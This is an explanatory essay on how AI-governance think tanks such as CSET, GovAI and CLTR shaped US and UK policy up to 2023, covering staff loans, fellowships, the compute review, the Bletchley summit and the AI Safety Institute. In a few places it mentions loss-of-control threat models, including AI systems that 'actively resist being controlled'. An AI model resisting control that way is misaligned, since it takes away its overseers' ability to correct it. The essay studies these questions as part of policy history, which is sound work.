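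The practical advice was to target the fake accounts that spread machine-written text rather than the text itself, which nobody could reliably recognise. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) highlighted the researchers' statement that no existing system could replace the entire Russian operation. Someone still had to create and run the accounts. The advice did not depend on how good GPT-3 was, so it was just as usable after ChatGPT.

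The study's cost estimates were soon out of date, as ChatGPT was free to use eighteen months after the study came out. Lohn thought a billion tweets might cost tens of millions of dollars, perhaps as much as $100 million, which a government could afford but a lone hacker could not. He also predicted, however, that open-source models would eventually make the same tools available to almost anyone.

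OpenAI appears to have used the study. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites research, almost certainly CSET's, showing that GPT-3 could do "tasks relevant to changing the narrative on a topic". The citation comes from a company rather than a government, and OpenAI had supplied the model for the tests. Still, it suggests that people who had to judge a new model's dangers in early 2023 found the study worth consulting.

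### The questions officials had in 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 opens with questions, including whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. CSET had run experiments relevant to the propaganda question. *AI Accidents* has one sentence on loss of control, about systems that "actively resist being controlled", either by design or because they learned to during training. The story that follows is about an autopilot that overrides its pilots because its designers built it to smooth out sudden movements, not because it learned to resist.

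None of the twelve stories involves a general-purpose model. Each system has one job in one place, so its makers could in principle list what might go wrong. A company that releases a chatbot has no such list, because its customers use the same model for homework, legal advice and programming. Arnold and Toner did note that people may trust a system too much when they can talk to it in simple questions and answers, and their worry about one model running in many places applies to chatbots better than to most of the machines in their stories.

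The GPT-3 study was ahead of its time in testing for dangerous capabilities. The researchers tested what harm someone could deliberately do with the model before it was open to the public, and papers on frontier AI from 2023 recommended tests of that kind. But the study covered only disinformation. *Hacking AI* is about attacks on AI systems, not attacks that an AI system helps to carry out, and none of these guides covered whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. CSET did publish a separate paper on automating cyberattacks in 2020, before language models could write much useful code.

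Two other reports came closer to discussing loss of control. Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, which CNAS published in 2018, has the phrase in its subtitle. Danzig expected armed forces to lose control of complicated new technologies through accidents, sabotage and unforeseen interactions. He pointed out that deterrence does nothing to prevent accidents, though it may prevent attacks, and he did not think that keeping a human in charge was a reliable safeguard either. He wanted the United States to plan for such failures together with its rivals. His argument covers biology and computer networks as well as AI, and it concerns people who no longer understand their own weapons, with little about machines that have their own aims.

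The British equivalent was *Future Proof*, which Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther wrote for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2021. It covers extreme risks in general, with AI alongside biological threats. *Future Proof* treats the escape of very capable AI from human control as a serious possibility, but its recommendations are modest. It calls on the government to follow progress in AI more closely, hire more people with technical knowledge and keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. An official could act on the first two without deciding whether the fear of losing control of AI was justified. This was an advantage in 2021, when few ministers would have wanted to defend that fear in public.

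The gap in CSET's guides on AI that resists its makers may have had a similar cause. An official in 2021 could easily believe that software might black out a city, but this danger would have sounded like science fiction. A young think tank that wanted a hearing at the Pentagon had good reason not to lead with it. As a result, officials who began to hear about the danger in the spring of 2023 had little from CSET to help them judge it.

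### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. It is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST advises them to decide who is responsible for the risks, work out what the risks are in a particular use, measure them and then deal with the worst. It calls these functions govern, map, measure and manage.

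In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress ordered NIST to write the framework, so CSET's guides are not the reason it exists. Arnold and Toner mentioned that order in their brief six months later and presented their testbed as an addition to the framework.

NIST asked for ideas for the framework in July 2021 and for comments on two drafts in 2022, and companies, academics and campaigners responded. A think tank deserves credit for a passage only if its comment made a distinctive point that the earlier draft lacked and the next version included.

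The framework's resemblances to CSET's guides are too general to pass that test. NIST names misleading inputs and corrupted training data as common security concerns. Lohn had explained both to policymakers in 2020, but NIST's own computer scientists had already described them in a draft glossary of such attacks in October 2019. On accidents, NIST says each organisation should have ways to test its systems, identify incidents and share information. Arnold and Toner wanted a national collection of reports and perhaps a legal duty to contribute. The framework contains neither, and it does not set up their testbed.

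The framework's passage closest to the concerns of CSET's main funder says that where an AI system poses catastrophic risks, its developers should stop work safely until they can manage them. *AI Accidents* contains no such rule, so the passage did not come from that brief, though someone may have asked for it in a comment. CSET's guides may well have helped the people who wrote or commented on the framework understand the subject. That would be useful, but it would not count as uptake in any of the four senses.

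NIST's framework has very little on general-purpose models, although the agency had two years, a mandate from Congress and advice from across the industry. The agency published a separate guide to the risks of generative AI in July 2024.

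## The people these institutes trained and where they worked by 2023

Officials could read CSET's guides to learn what an AI accident was, but anyone writing a rule in 2023 also needed people who could answer questions, ideally working nearby. The institutes had been training such people for several years, and some already worked in government.

Some of the people these institutes trained held research jobs there for years and then took a government post. Others began with a fellowship of a few months, which gave them a first project and some contacts, and then looked for permanent work. A few stayed on an institute's payroll while working temporarily for a government.

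CSET trained people mainly by employing them. By August 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and listed former colleagues working at the National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), Congress and Stanford University. Some current staff were serving as fellows in Congress and the executive branch. CSET gave no numbers for these groups, so it is unclear what share of its staff reached government.

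### How a university lends someone to the White House

American agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 without going through ordinary federal hiring. The agency and the home institution sign a written agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by another two.

The Office of Personnel Management's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* sets out the conditions for borrowing staff from other institutions. They must have held a regular job at their home institution for at least 90 days. Universities qualify automatically, but an agency must first certify most non-profits. A CSET researcher could therefore go through Georgetown, but someone who had just finished a three-month fellowship would not qualify.

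In the usual kind of loan, the person remains an employee of the home institution, which keeps paying salary and benefits. The agency may reimburse all, some or none of the cost. The borrowed person must obey federal conflict-of-interest law, and either side can end the loan at any time. The personnel office tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent jobs or use the programme to help people change careers.

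In *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined four agencies likely to use the Act. Borrowed staff made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at each. The agencies seldom advertised these loans and mostly arranged them through people they already knew. The White House, which was not one of the four, found Ben Buchanan the same way.

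Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) described the terms, using documents the Examiner had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. If the reimbursement was complete, as the article implies, taxpayers paid for his work and Georgetown only advanced the money. By contrast, a non-profit funded by Open Philanthropy paid the Horizon fellows' salaries.

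(The article is less reliable on chips, where it appears to confuse the 2022 export controls with the later diffusion rule.)

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had kept strictly to the law and ethics requirements, and that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same Act to hire AI experts. His reply fits how these loans work, though Georgetown was still his employer and could have recalled him.

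Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that people on such loans might be serving their institutions' funders. As GAO describes it, the conflict-of-interest law bars borrowed staff from matters that would directly affect their own finances or their employer's. That doesn't settle Cruz's complaint, which is about the employer's donors.

According to the author biographies in *The New Fire*, Buchanan and his co-author Andrew Imbrie, both of CSET, were on leave, Buchanan at OSTP and Imbrie at the State Department. Buchanan later became a director at the National Security Council and, in June 2023, the president's special adviser on AI, according to Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024). By then he had spent two years learning how the White House makes decisions, which he could not have learned at a think tank.

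### From a fellowship to RAND

GovAI took on people at an earlier stage. Its first fellowship cohort had four members and very little structure. It took 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023, each for three months of research in Oxford. From the start of 2023 to the spring of 2024, it also hosted 13 research scholars in one-year posts. The 2022 and 2023 fellows and the scholars add up to at most 49 people, and probably fewer, because some fellows came back as scholars.

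Lennart Heim joined the winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) with what the centre calls "limited experience", became a research scholar and then joined the staff. He specialised in compute and is credited on at least a dozen of the 60-odd pieces that GovAI counted between January 2023 and March 2024, including one on how customers can use export-controlled chips by renting them online. He then left to lead work on technical governance at RAND, but kept an affiliation with GovAI.

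The whole path took about two years. Heim was evidently very good at the work, but it also helped that the field was nearly empty. Becoming a leading authority in an established field such as tax law takes longer. GovAI says his research shaped policy in both Britain and the United States, though it names no rule that he changed.

### Where twelve of them were in 2023

The careers below are among the easiest to trace, so they are more successful than average. Some dates are approximate. GovAI's descriptions of its staff are from May 2024, and GovAI's *Team*, which covers some former leaders, is from late 2026.

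| Person | Role at the institute | Post in 2023 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Matheny | CSET, founding director, 2019–21 | Head of RAND | Washington Examiner |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET, head of its cybersecurity project until 2021 | White House; special adviser on AI from June | Washington AI Network |
| Helen Toner | CSET, from 2019 | CSET; director of strategy by May 2024 | Centre for the Governance of AI |
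| Lennart Heim | GovAI, fellow, scholar, then staff | GovAI; left for RAND by May 2024 | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Markus Anderljung | GovAI, formerly deputy director | GovAI, after a 2022 secondment to the British Cabinet Office | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Jonas Schuett | Legal Priorities Project, then GovAI from 2022 | GovAI, research on risk management | Centre for the Governance of AI |
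| Elizabeth Seger | GovAI, research scholar | GovAI, research on open-source models | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Ben Clifford | GovAI, research scholar | Worked with the British government on the AI Safety Summit | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Emma Bluemke | GovAI, research manager for about two years | GovAI; left for Anthropic by May 2024 | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Anne le Roux | GovAI, founding team of 2021 | Anthropic, chief of staff to the president, from early 2023 | Centre for the Governance of AI |
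| Allan Dafoe | GovAI, founder and first director | Google DeepMind | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Jade Leung | GovAI, co-founder | OpenAI; later the British AI Safety Institute | GovAI |

Of the twelve, only Buchanan was in government for the whole of 2023. Including Tarun Chhabra and Khan, the former CSET researchers who had gone to the National Security Council, would raise the number in government. Even so, most of these people could advise officials in 2023 but had no authority to make decisions.

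### Training or selection

The institutes may have taught these people what they knew, or they may have picked people who would have reached similar posts anyway.

The senior people had most of their expertise before they came to the institutes. Matheny had run an intelligence research agency before he founded CSET. Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he began exploring AI in 2014 or 2015, at least three years before CSET opened. Sometime between 2018 and 2020, he became convinced that computing power was decisive, as researchers established "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably with more compute. He was at CSET for part of that time, so the centre may have helped him work the idea out.

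Heim is better evidence that the training helped, since by GovAI's account he knew little about the field when he arrived. But GovAI chose him as an example to promote its programmes, and it would be unlikely to choose a fellow who had learned nothing.

In a GovAI survey of former fellows, reported in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the average respondent thought that the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and would increase their impact by 50%. These are guesses about what would have happened without the fellowship, made by people who probably felt grateful for it. If the one-year figure is right, it is compatible with both readings. The typical fellow would have reached the same point without GovAI, a year later. That delay would usually matter little, but someone who was ready in 2023 instead of 2024 could work on the first AI Safety Summit.

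Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help show whether a fellowship changed their careers. GovAI had 670 applicants for its 24 fellowships in 2023, about 28 for each place, and any group chosen that strictly should do well later. But the last few people it accepted and the first few it rejected were presumably much alike. Suppose 12 of the 24 fellows worked in government two years later. If 11 of the next 24 applicants on the list did too, the fellowship made almost no difference to who got there. If only 4 did, it probably made a large difference. Chance matters in groups this small, so GovAI would need to combine several years of results or choose among its finalists by lottery.

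Even a large gap would not prove that the fellows had learned more. They might have got their jobs through GovAI's name and contacts, and former fellows told GovAI that the contacts had helped their careers a great deal. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of connections, someone would have to test what both groups knew.

Comparing GovAI's fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected is also difficult in practice, because people turned down by one programme often join another. The comparison might therefore measure GovAI against its competitors rather than against no training. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, covers 647 participants in nine fellowships. Of the 118 from GovAI, about a fifth had also done another fellowship. The analysis also found that around 80% of the former fellows still worked in AI safety, but it only covers people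 who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field have less reason to do so. It does not show how many would have entered the field anyway.

Claire Dennis's career shows how hard it is to credit any one institution. She was an American diplomat before she joined GovAI as a research scholar, and she had also completed a fellowship at ERA, another programme for newcomers to AI policy. She now works on AI governance at Microsoft, according to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*. GovAI, ERA and the State Department could all count her as a success.

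The institutes deserve credit for paying people to study a subject full-time before many other employers would. Khan might well have reached the National Security Council without CSET, but he would probably have known much less about lithography when he got there.

### Companies wanted the same people

AI companies were also hiring. GovAI's review of 2023 lists Heim, le Roux and Bluemke as notable departures, and the last two went to Anthropic. Le Roux had helped set up the independent GovAI, and Bluemke had built up the fellowships from that first cohort of four, so GovAI lost people who knew how to train others. Dafoe and Leung, who had led the institute in its early years, had also gone to AI companies.

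GovAI counts jobs at AI companies among its successes, which is reasonable because it wants to improve companies' decisions as well as governments'. But a specialist at Google DeepMind can't draft a regulation for a ministry, and her employer has an interest in any advice she gives one. People who join companies can still move to government later, as Leung did when she joined the British government.

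Governments found it hard to compete for these people. Officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told the Government Accountability Office that DARPA's salary limits were among the biggest obstacles to borrowing staff. People who understood both the technology and government were especially scarce. GovAI had nine research scholars in May 2024. Two of them, Alan Chan and Ben Bucknall, had a background in technical research. Three others had worked for the American, British or German government. None of the nine had experience in both technical research and government, although Peter Wills, a lawyer with an engineering degree who had clerked at Canada's Supreme Court, came close. GovAI planned to look harder for technical skills in its next scholars.

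In early 2023 GovAI also ran an eight-week trial course on AI and its risks for current and future American policy staff, with guided reading, workshops and seminars. It called the results encouraging but did not repeat the course in 2024.

The surge of newcomers came after demand had already risen. Applications for GovAI's fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, which GovAI says was more than a hundredfold increase over three years. That implies fewer than 100 applications in about 2021, when people would have had to start in order to be experienced by 2023.

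## GovAI's path from Oxford to advising the British government

GovAI was part of the University of Oxford until 2021. Its policy team was four months old when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within seven months of that release the British prime minister had announced a global summit on the dangers of advanced AI. Some of GovAI's staff had already worked in Whitehall by then, but ministers had many other advisers.

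### Leaving Oxford

Allan Dafoe came to AI from the study of war and diplomacy, and he led the Yale and Oxford research groups that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) replaced in 2018. His *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, from the same year, consists largely of questions, such as when a state would want to take control of an AI company, which legal tools it could use, and how likely governments were to treat AI research as a matter of national security. GovAI credits the agenda with helping to "define and shape" the field. This is believable because the field was so small in 2018 that newcomers had few other places to look for a topic. But the agenda did not offer rules that officials could put into a regulation, nor was it meant to.

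In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI company, offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his position there. GovAI left the university and became a non-profit. It had considered a similar move before, partly to escape the university's administration, and most of its members already worked at other universities, companies or think tanks.

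Ben Garfinkel became acting director, and Dafoe stayed on as president. GovAI also set up a five-member advisory board that included Dafoe, Helen Toner of CSET and Tasha McCauley. Dafoe worked at DeepMind, and Toner and McCauley were directors of OpenAI. These were close ties for an institute that meant to study the regulation of AI companies. GovAI did not accept money from companies, and it planned to exclude anyone with a clear conflict of interest from the relevant decision. Such rules can stop someone from blocking an awkward paper, but they do little to keep researchers from avoiding sensitive subjects.

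Garfinkel expected independence to make hiring and fundraising more flexible, and he wanted to bring research closer to policy. GovAI listed 24 publications by its own team for 2021, including a history of the failed plan to put nuclear weapons under international control after 1945. Only six of the 24 came under law and policy, and only one of those advised the British government. This was the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, the report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung of GovAI helped to write.

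### A policy team of three

GovAI announced its policy team in August 2022. Anderljung led it. Lennart Heim specialised in compute, and Jonas Schuett in how companies govern themselves. The team wanted to work out what governments and AI companies should do over the next few years, and expected to "lean heavily on other actors" to argue for its conclusions.

The team began with three subjects, which it called bets. The first was whether governments could use compute to monitor powerful AI or restrict access to it. The second was what boards, ethics committees and risk managers could do inside an AI company. The third was regulation, including whether rules should apply to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The team planned to try several methods, including starting from a good outcome, such as a treaty that works, and reasoning backwards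 to what someone would have to do now.

All three subjects became urgent in 2023, so GovAI had chosen well. But in August 2022 it was still asking whether compute was a useful way to govern AI and whether foundation models should have their own rules. It published answers in its papers on frontier AI, when there was already demand for them.

GovAI had access to officials before the team existed. Anderljung and Schuett had spent a few months that spring working on AI regulation, on loan to the Cabinet Office's Brexit Opportunities Unit. GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* describes his post as senior AI policy specialist. The British government had therefore reached the third level of uptake, borrowing staff, before ChatGPT was released. It is unclear what difference the loan made. The government kept to its plan to leave AI to existing regulators, each in its own field.

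GovAI had also begun to answer official requests for advice. Between May and August 2022 it replied to three, which concerned NIST's risk framework, an American plan to give academics access to compute, and a British review of the country's computing needs.

### What the compute review took from GovAI

Heim and Anderljung (2022) wrote a submission to the British review, *Future of Compute Review*, that treats compute as a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm as well as more good. The compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months and had grown 55 million-fold in 12 years. The amount and quality of data matter too, but compute is easier to measure because computations can be counted and there was no agreed measure of data quality.

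They drew two practical proposals from this, in case the government decided to provide compute to researchers. Projects that asked for more compute should go through stricter reviews, and the government should host models that outsiders could use over the internet but not download. The government could then watch for misuse, and independent researchers could examine models they could not afford to run. To show what misuse might look like, Heim and Anderljung cited scientists who had set their drug-discovery software to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It proposed several that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

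They were less sure about the public supply of compute itself, and asked whether academics might do better with money, which they could spend on staff or data if they preferred.

The panel's report, the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, came out in March 2023 and recommended a national AI Research Resource. According to techUK's *Future of Compute Review report published*, the government immediately outlined plans for more computing capacity dedicated to AI research.

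In their *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) welcomed the resource but called the review "a missed opportunity". Jess Whittlestone was CLTR's head of AI policy, and her co-authors came from GovAI, Cambridge and OpenAI. They complained that the panel had given the new risks of compute-heavy AI one short paragraph and no recommendations. They repeated the proposal for stricter reviews and added that companies should report very large training runs and perhaps, later, need a licence for them. They also wanted know-your-customer rules for firms that rent out very large amounts of compute.

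In this case both GovAI's advice and the official response are public, and the result is poor for GovAI. The panel accepted the part that GovAI itself had doubts about, which other people also wanted and American officials were already planning, and left out the distinctive part. It can't have overlooked the argument, because another submission, *Future of compute review*, by experts from academia, industry and government, also said that compute-intensive AI brings risks the government must manage.

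### From the white paper to the summit announcement

The government's white paper on AI regulation, published at the end of March 2023, left regulation to existing regulators and proposed no new law for the time being. It mentioned existential risk only in passing, as unlikely but serious. Official policy still reflected little of the institutes' main concern four months after ChatGPT's release and a year after GovAI's staff had gone to the Cabinet Office.

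In April the government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, Computer Weekly reported. Ministers later told Parliament that the money was to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI", which suggests that at first they cared at least as much about using AI as about its dangers.

On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement afterwards listed existential threats among the risks discussed. GovAI's connection to this meeting was indirect at most. Each company employed someone who had helped build GovAI (Leung at OpenAI, Dafoe at DeepMind and Anne le Roux at Anthropic), but there is no evidence that any of them shaped what their employers told Sunak. The company heads had their own views and signed the extinction statement six days later. A prime minister is also likely to take a warning from the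 people who build the systems more seriously than a memo from a non-profit.

In June Sunak announced that Britain would hold a global summit on AI safety, and the government made Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the Financial Times in April about companies racing to build "God-like AI", so no think tank had to persuade him of the risks. Some people criticised the summit plan for adding another process to a crowded field, according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023).

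The institutes published proposals within weeks. On 16 June, according to its own list, GovAI published a plan by Nikhil Mulani and CLTR's Whittlestone for AI companies to share information with the government's Office for AI. On 9 July it published Garfinkel and Heim's ideas for the summit. An institute that first had to hire people could not have moved so fast.

CLTR worked more directly with officials. It had two people until 2022, when, according to CLTR, it planned to grow to six by the summer. Whittlestone, one of the recruits, had already advised the Office for AI. CLTR's *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit* describes workshops it ran with RAND Europe and the Office for AI before the summit to get outside opinions on policy options for foundation models. CLTR wanted governments to commit to making AI companies report on their work and to passing regulation by a set date, such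 as the end of 2024. It also worried that the summit would mostly be a conversation between national leaders and the heads of AI companies.

### Who worked with the Taskforce

The Taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023, when it published its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Its job was now to build a team inside government that could test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It argued that a neutral party had to do the testing, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

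Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, according to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*. The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, was also a member. Neither GovAI nor CLTR had anyone on the board.

GovAI was not among the Taskforce's named partners either. Hogarth (2023) reported on 30 October that he had tripled the size of the research team and had 11 partner organisations. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* names nine partners, including RAND, the Center for AI Safety and several small firms and non-profits that test or attack AI systems. GovAI's absence does not count much against it, since the Taskforce mainly needed technical work and GovAI's staff wrote about policy. But the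 absence does show that this part of the British effort could go ahead without GovAI as a formal partner.

Just before the summit, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to nine practices for AI companies. CLTR's *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* states that CLTR contributed to and reviewed parts of the guide, especially on sharing information with governments and managing risk inside companies. Whittlestone had been writing about information sharing since June, so the claim is plausible. This is the best British candidate for the highest level of uptake, in which a government adopts an institute's text. But CLTR doesn't identify the passages, and "reviewed" can mean correcting an official's draft. Companies were also free to ignore the guide. A member of a team that checked six large AI companies against the guide's 42 points warned,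 in an account published by the University of Cambridge, that some companies were putting in less work than others.

GovAI's own contribution is harder to see. The Centre for the Governance of AI reports that it wrote memos, seconded people to the science department and spoke at the summit, but it doesn't say what the memos recommended, how many people it seconded or what they worked on.

### GovAI's summit proposal and the Bletchley Declaration

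Garfinkel and Heim based *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish* on a small workshop that GovAI held without the government. The paper lists six kinds of useful outcome and makes a case for inviting China.

The UK government (2023) counted about 150 people at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). On the second day, a smaller group of governments and ten companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023).

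| Garfinkel and Heim's suggestion | The Declaration | Other results of the summit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shared statement that extreme risks are a global priority | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and calls for urgent work to understand it | |
| The beginnings of new international institutions | Supports a network of scientific research; otherwise prefers existing bodies | An international scientific report led by Bengio, with an advisory panel |
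| Publicity for British policies, including model testing and plans for licensing | None | A British AI Safety Institute; no licensing |
| Promises from AI companies, such as a minimum share of resources for safety, or a pause after worrying test results | Encourages companies to be open about their plans | Companies agreed to government testing; no minimum share or agreed pause |
| Wider understanding of the risks | Names misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Separate discussions of each kind of risk |
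| Annual summits | Countries expect to meet again in 2024 | South Korea agreed to host the next one |
| China's participation, with smaller meetings for some subjects | China signed | China is not on the list for the testing agreement |

At first sight, the match looks strong. The summit produced something under every heading, and its arrangement for China is close to what Garfinkel and Heim described. They thought the summit might be a rare chance to include China, because the OECD and the G7 would leave it out by default. They also reported the worry that people would speak less freely in front of Chinese officials, and noted that side meetings could help.

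But most of these headings would fit any successful summit. Governments that meet usually issue a statement, advertise their own policies and agree to meet again, and Britain had its own reasons to invite China, a leading AI power. The paper's more distinctive ideas were a licensing regime, a minimum share of resources for safety and an agreed trigger for pausing development, and the summit adopted none of them. The Declaration therefore contains nothing that clearly came from the paper. Garfinkel and Heim presented these ideas as possibilities from a workshop, so the omission doesn't mean that the government rejected GovAI's considered advice.

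Officials also had plenty of other material. Matt Clifford published five objectives in September, including a shared understanding of frontier risks and a process for international collaboration, according to *On the UK Summit*. They overlap a good deal with GovAI's list from two months earlier, but both lists are equally general. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, went further than GovAI and wrote a complete draft declaration, described in its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023). Davies and Birtwistle (2023) of the Ada Lovelace Institute also offered advice in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*.

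It is easier to check whether CLTR got what it wanted, because it had asked for specific things. Companies did explain their safety policies in public, as CLTR had wanted, though they did so at the government's request. CLTR did not get a duty to report or a date for regulation.

Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues later judged the summit "largely a success" in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*. One of them, Ben Clifford, had worked with the government on the summit, so they were partly assessing their own work, but people with less at stake largely agreed. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how well the British government works, thought the results were relatively narrow but close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's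 National Cyber Security Centre, defended the summit as a step forward for AI safety.

### The AI Safety Institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and the government launched it at the summit. The Taskforce became the institute, with Hogarth still in charge, as reported in TechMarketView's *AI Safety summit concludes, but was it a success* (2023). Its first task was to have tests ready for the models that companies would release in 2024. It could examine a model only if the company cooperated, because the testing agreement had no legal force. TechMarketView asked what would happen if the institute found a model to be harmful, and the agreement gives no answer. (The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.)

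The institutes had wanted something like this. In *Future Proof*, CLTR had asked for more technical staff, and in 2023 it asked for officials who could examine AI models themselves. But the Tony Blair Institute, a much larger think tank with no special interest in existential risk, had also proposed a national laboratory for testing AI in June 2023. Hogarth's team was doing much of the work by then or soon after, so the new institute largely made permanent something the government already had.

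GovAI's clearest contribution to it was people. Some of its former fellows took full-time jobs there, and Leung joined from OpenAI.

CLTR was pleased with the institute but pointed out that its testers look for dangers they have already thought of, so they can miss unexpected ones. CLTR also passed on the view that testing a model alone gives little information about what happens when millions of people use it.

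### Whether GovAI was "exceptionally well-positioned"

GovAI claims in its report on 2023 that it was "exceptionally well-positioned" to contribute to the summit and the safety institute. It did have a compute specialist, a record of answering British consultations and staff who had worked in the Cabinet Office. Few organisations had all of these when ChatGPT came out.

The word "exceptionally" is harder to accept because other organisations also worked closely with the government. CLTR had an office in Whitehall, ran workshops with the officials who worked on AI policy and has a specific claim to credit for part of a government publication. After the summit, Whittlestone began to spend one day a week at the science department, advising on regulation. RAND was an official partner of the Taskforce and ran the workshops with CLTR. The government told the UK Parliament that it had collected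 views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders" before the summit, so GovAI was one adviser among many, though that number is little evidence of whom the government listened to.

GovAI had good access to the British government in 2022, but the government took little of its advice. The big change in British policy came between April and June 2023, when ChatGPT was famous, the heads of the leading companies had warned Sunak in person and hundreds of scientists were signing public letters. GovAI helped the government act on its new concern, but there is little evidence that it caused that concern.

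### The complaint that a small network had taken over

Some critics thought that the institutes and their allies had far more power than this. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) claimed that "the weirdos have captured Westminster." It blamed beliefs about the far future, including effective altruism and longtermism, which it said would have stayed obscure without money from Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. Others objected more calmly to the summit's narrow scope. *After the Summit* (2023) notes that bias, privacy and deceptive content are the main problems with AI for many people, who could reasonably have expected the summit to focus on them.

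The government responded partly by consulting more widely. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met civil society groups to calm their fears, according to Tech Monitor, though many still protested. The summit's programme, reproduced in *The UK AI Safety Summit tomorrow*, had a session on election disruption, bias, crime and inequality as well as one on losing control of AI. The Declaration also affirms that fairness, privacy and human rights need attention, although its plan of action covers only frontier AI. In the speech that announced the institute, quoted in *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, Sunak played down the most extreme fear, telling people not to lose sleep over it "right now".

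CLTR responded that the two sides agreed more than they disagreed. Its staff attended events that others had organised around the summit and found that speakers there cared about both present and future harms. CLTR also urged the government to draw on a wider range of outside groups, which suggests it was not trying to keep rivals out.

Some facts support the critics. At least four of the nine Taskforce partners that techUK names had received money from Open Philanthropy, and CLTR, GovAI and RAND knew each other well. A minister who asked several of them for advice might hear much the same view each time and mistake it for independent agreement. But the Taskforce also drew on the intelligence services, and Parliament heard from people outside the network. When Hogarth appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September, the other witnesses were the head of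 the Alan Turing Institute, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and an executive from Stability AI, a company known for releasing its models openly (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

The government's refusal to adopt the think tanks' proposals is stronger evidence against capture. GovAI and CLTR had argued for reporting duties, possible licences and checks on people who rent large amounts of compute, but Britain made none of these compulsory in 2023. It took up their concern about frontier AI but left cooperation voluntary, which suited the AI companies. Much as CLTR had feared, only governments and companies took part in the testing agreement, the summit's most concrete result.

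## The frontier AI policy papers written in 2023

Between May and October 2023, GovAI and CLTR staff set out their proposals for reporting duties and licences in several long papers. They wrote these with academics, other think tanks and employees of the AI companies that such rules would govern. The papers are good evidence that the institutes could turn money, contacts and general knowledge into detailed advice within months. It is less clear how many independent opinions the papers' long author lists represent.

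### How a small network wrote so fast

The work started before most governments were asking for it. In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jade Leung and Anne le Roux, who had both helped to build GovAI, organised a workshop with Steven Adler on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) thank the workshop's participants in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which came out in May and proposed such tests.

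GovAI's staff worked even faster on a survey of what AI companies should do to be safe. They opened it on 26 April, held an online workshop on 5 May and closed the survey on 8 May. They published the results that month in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.

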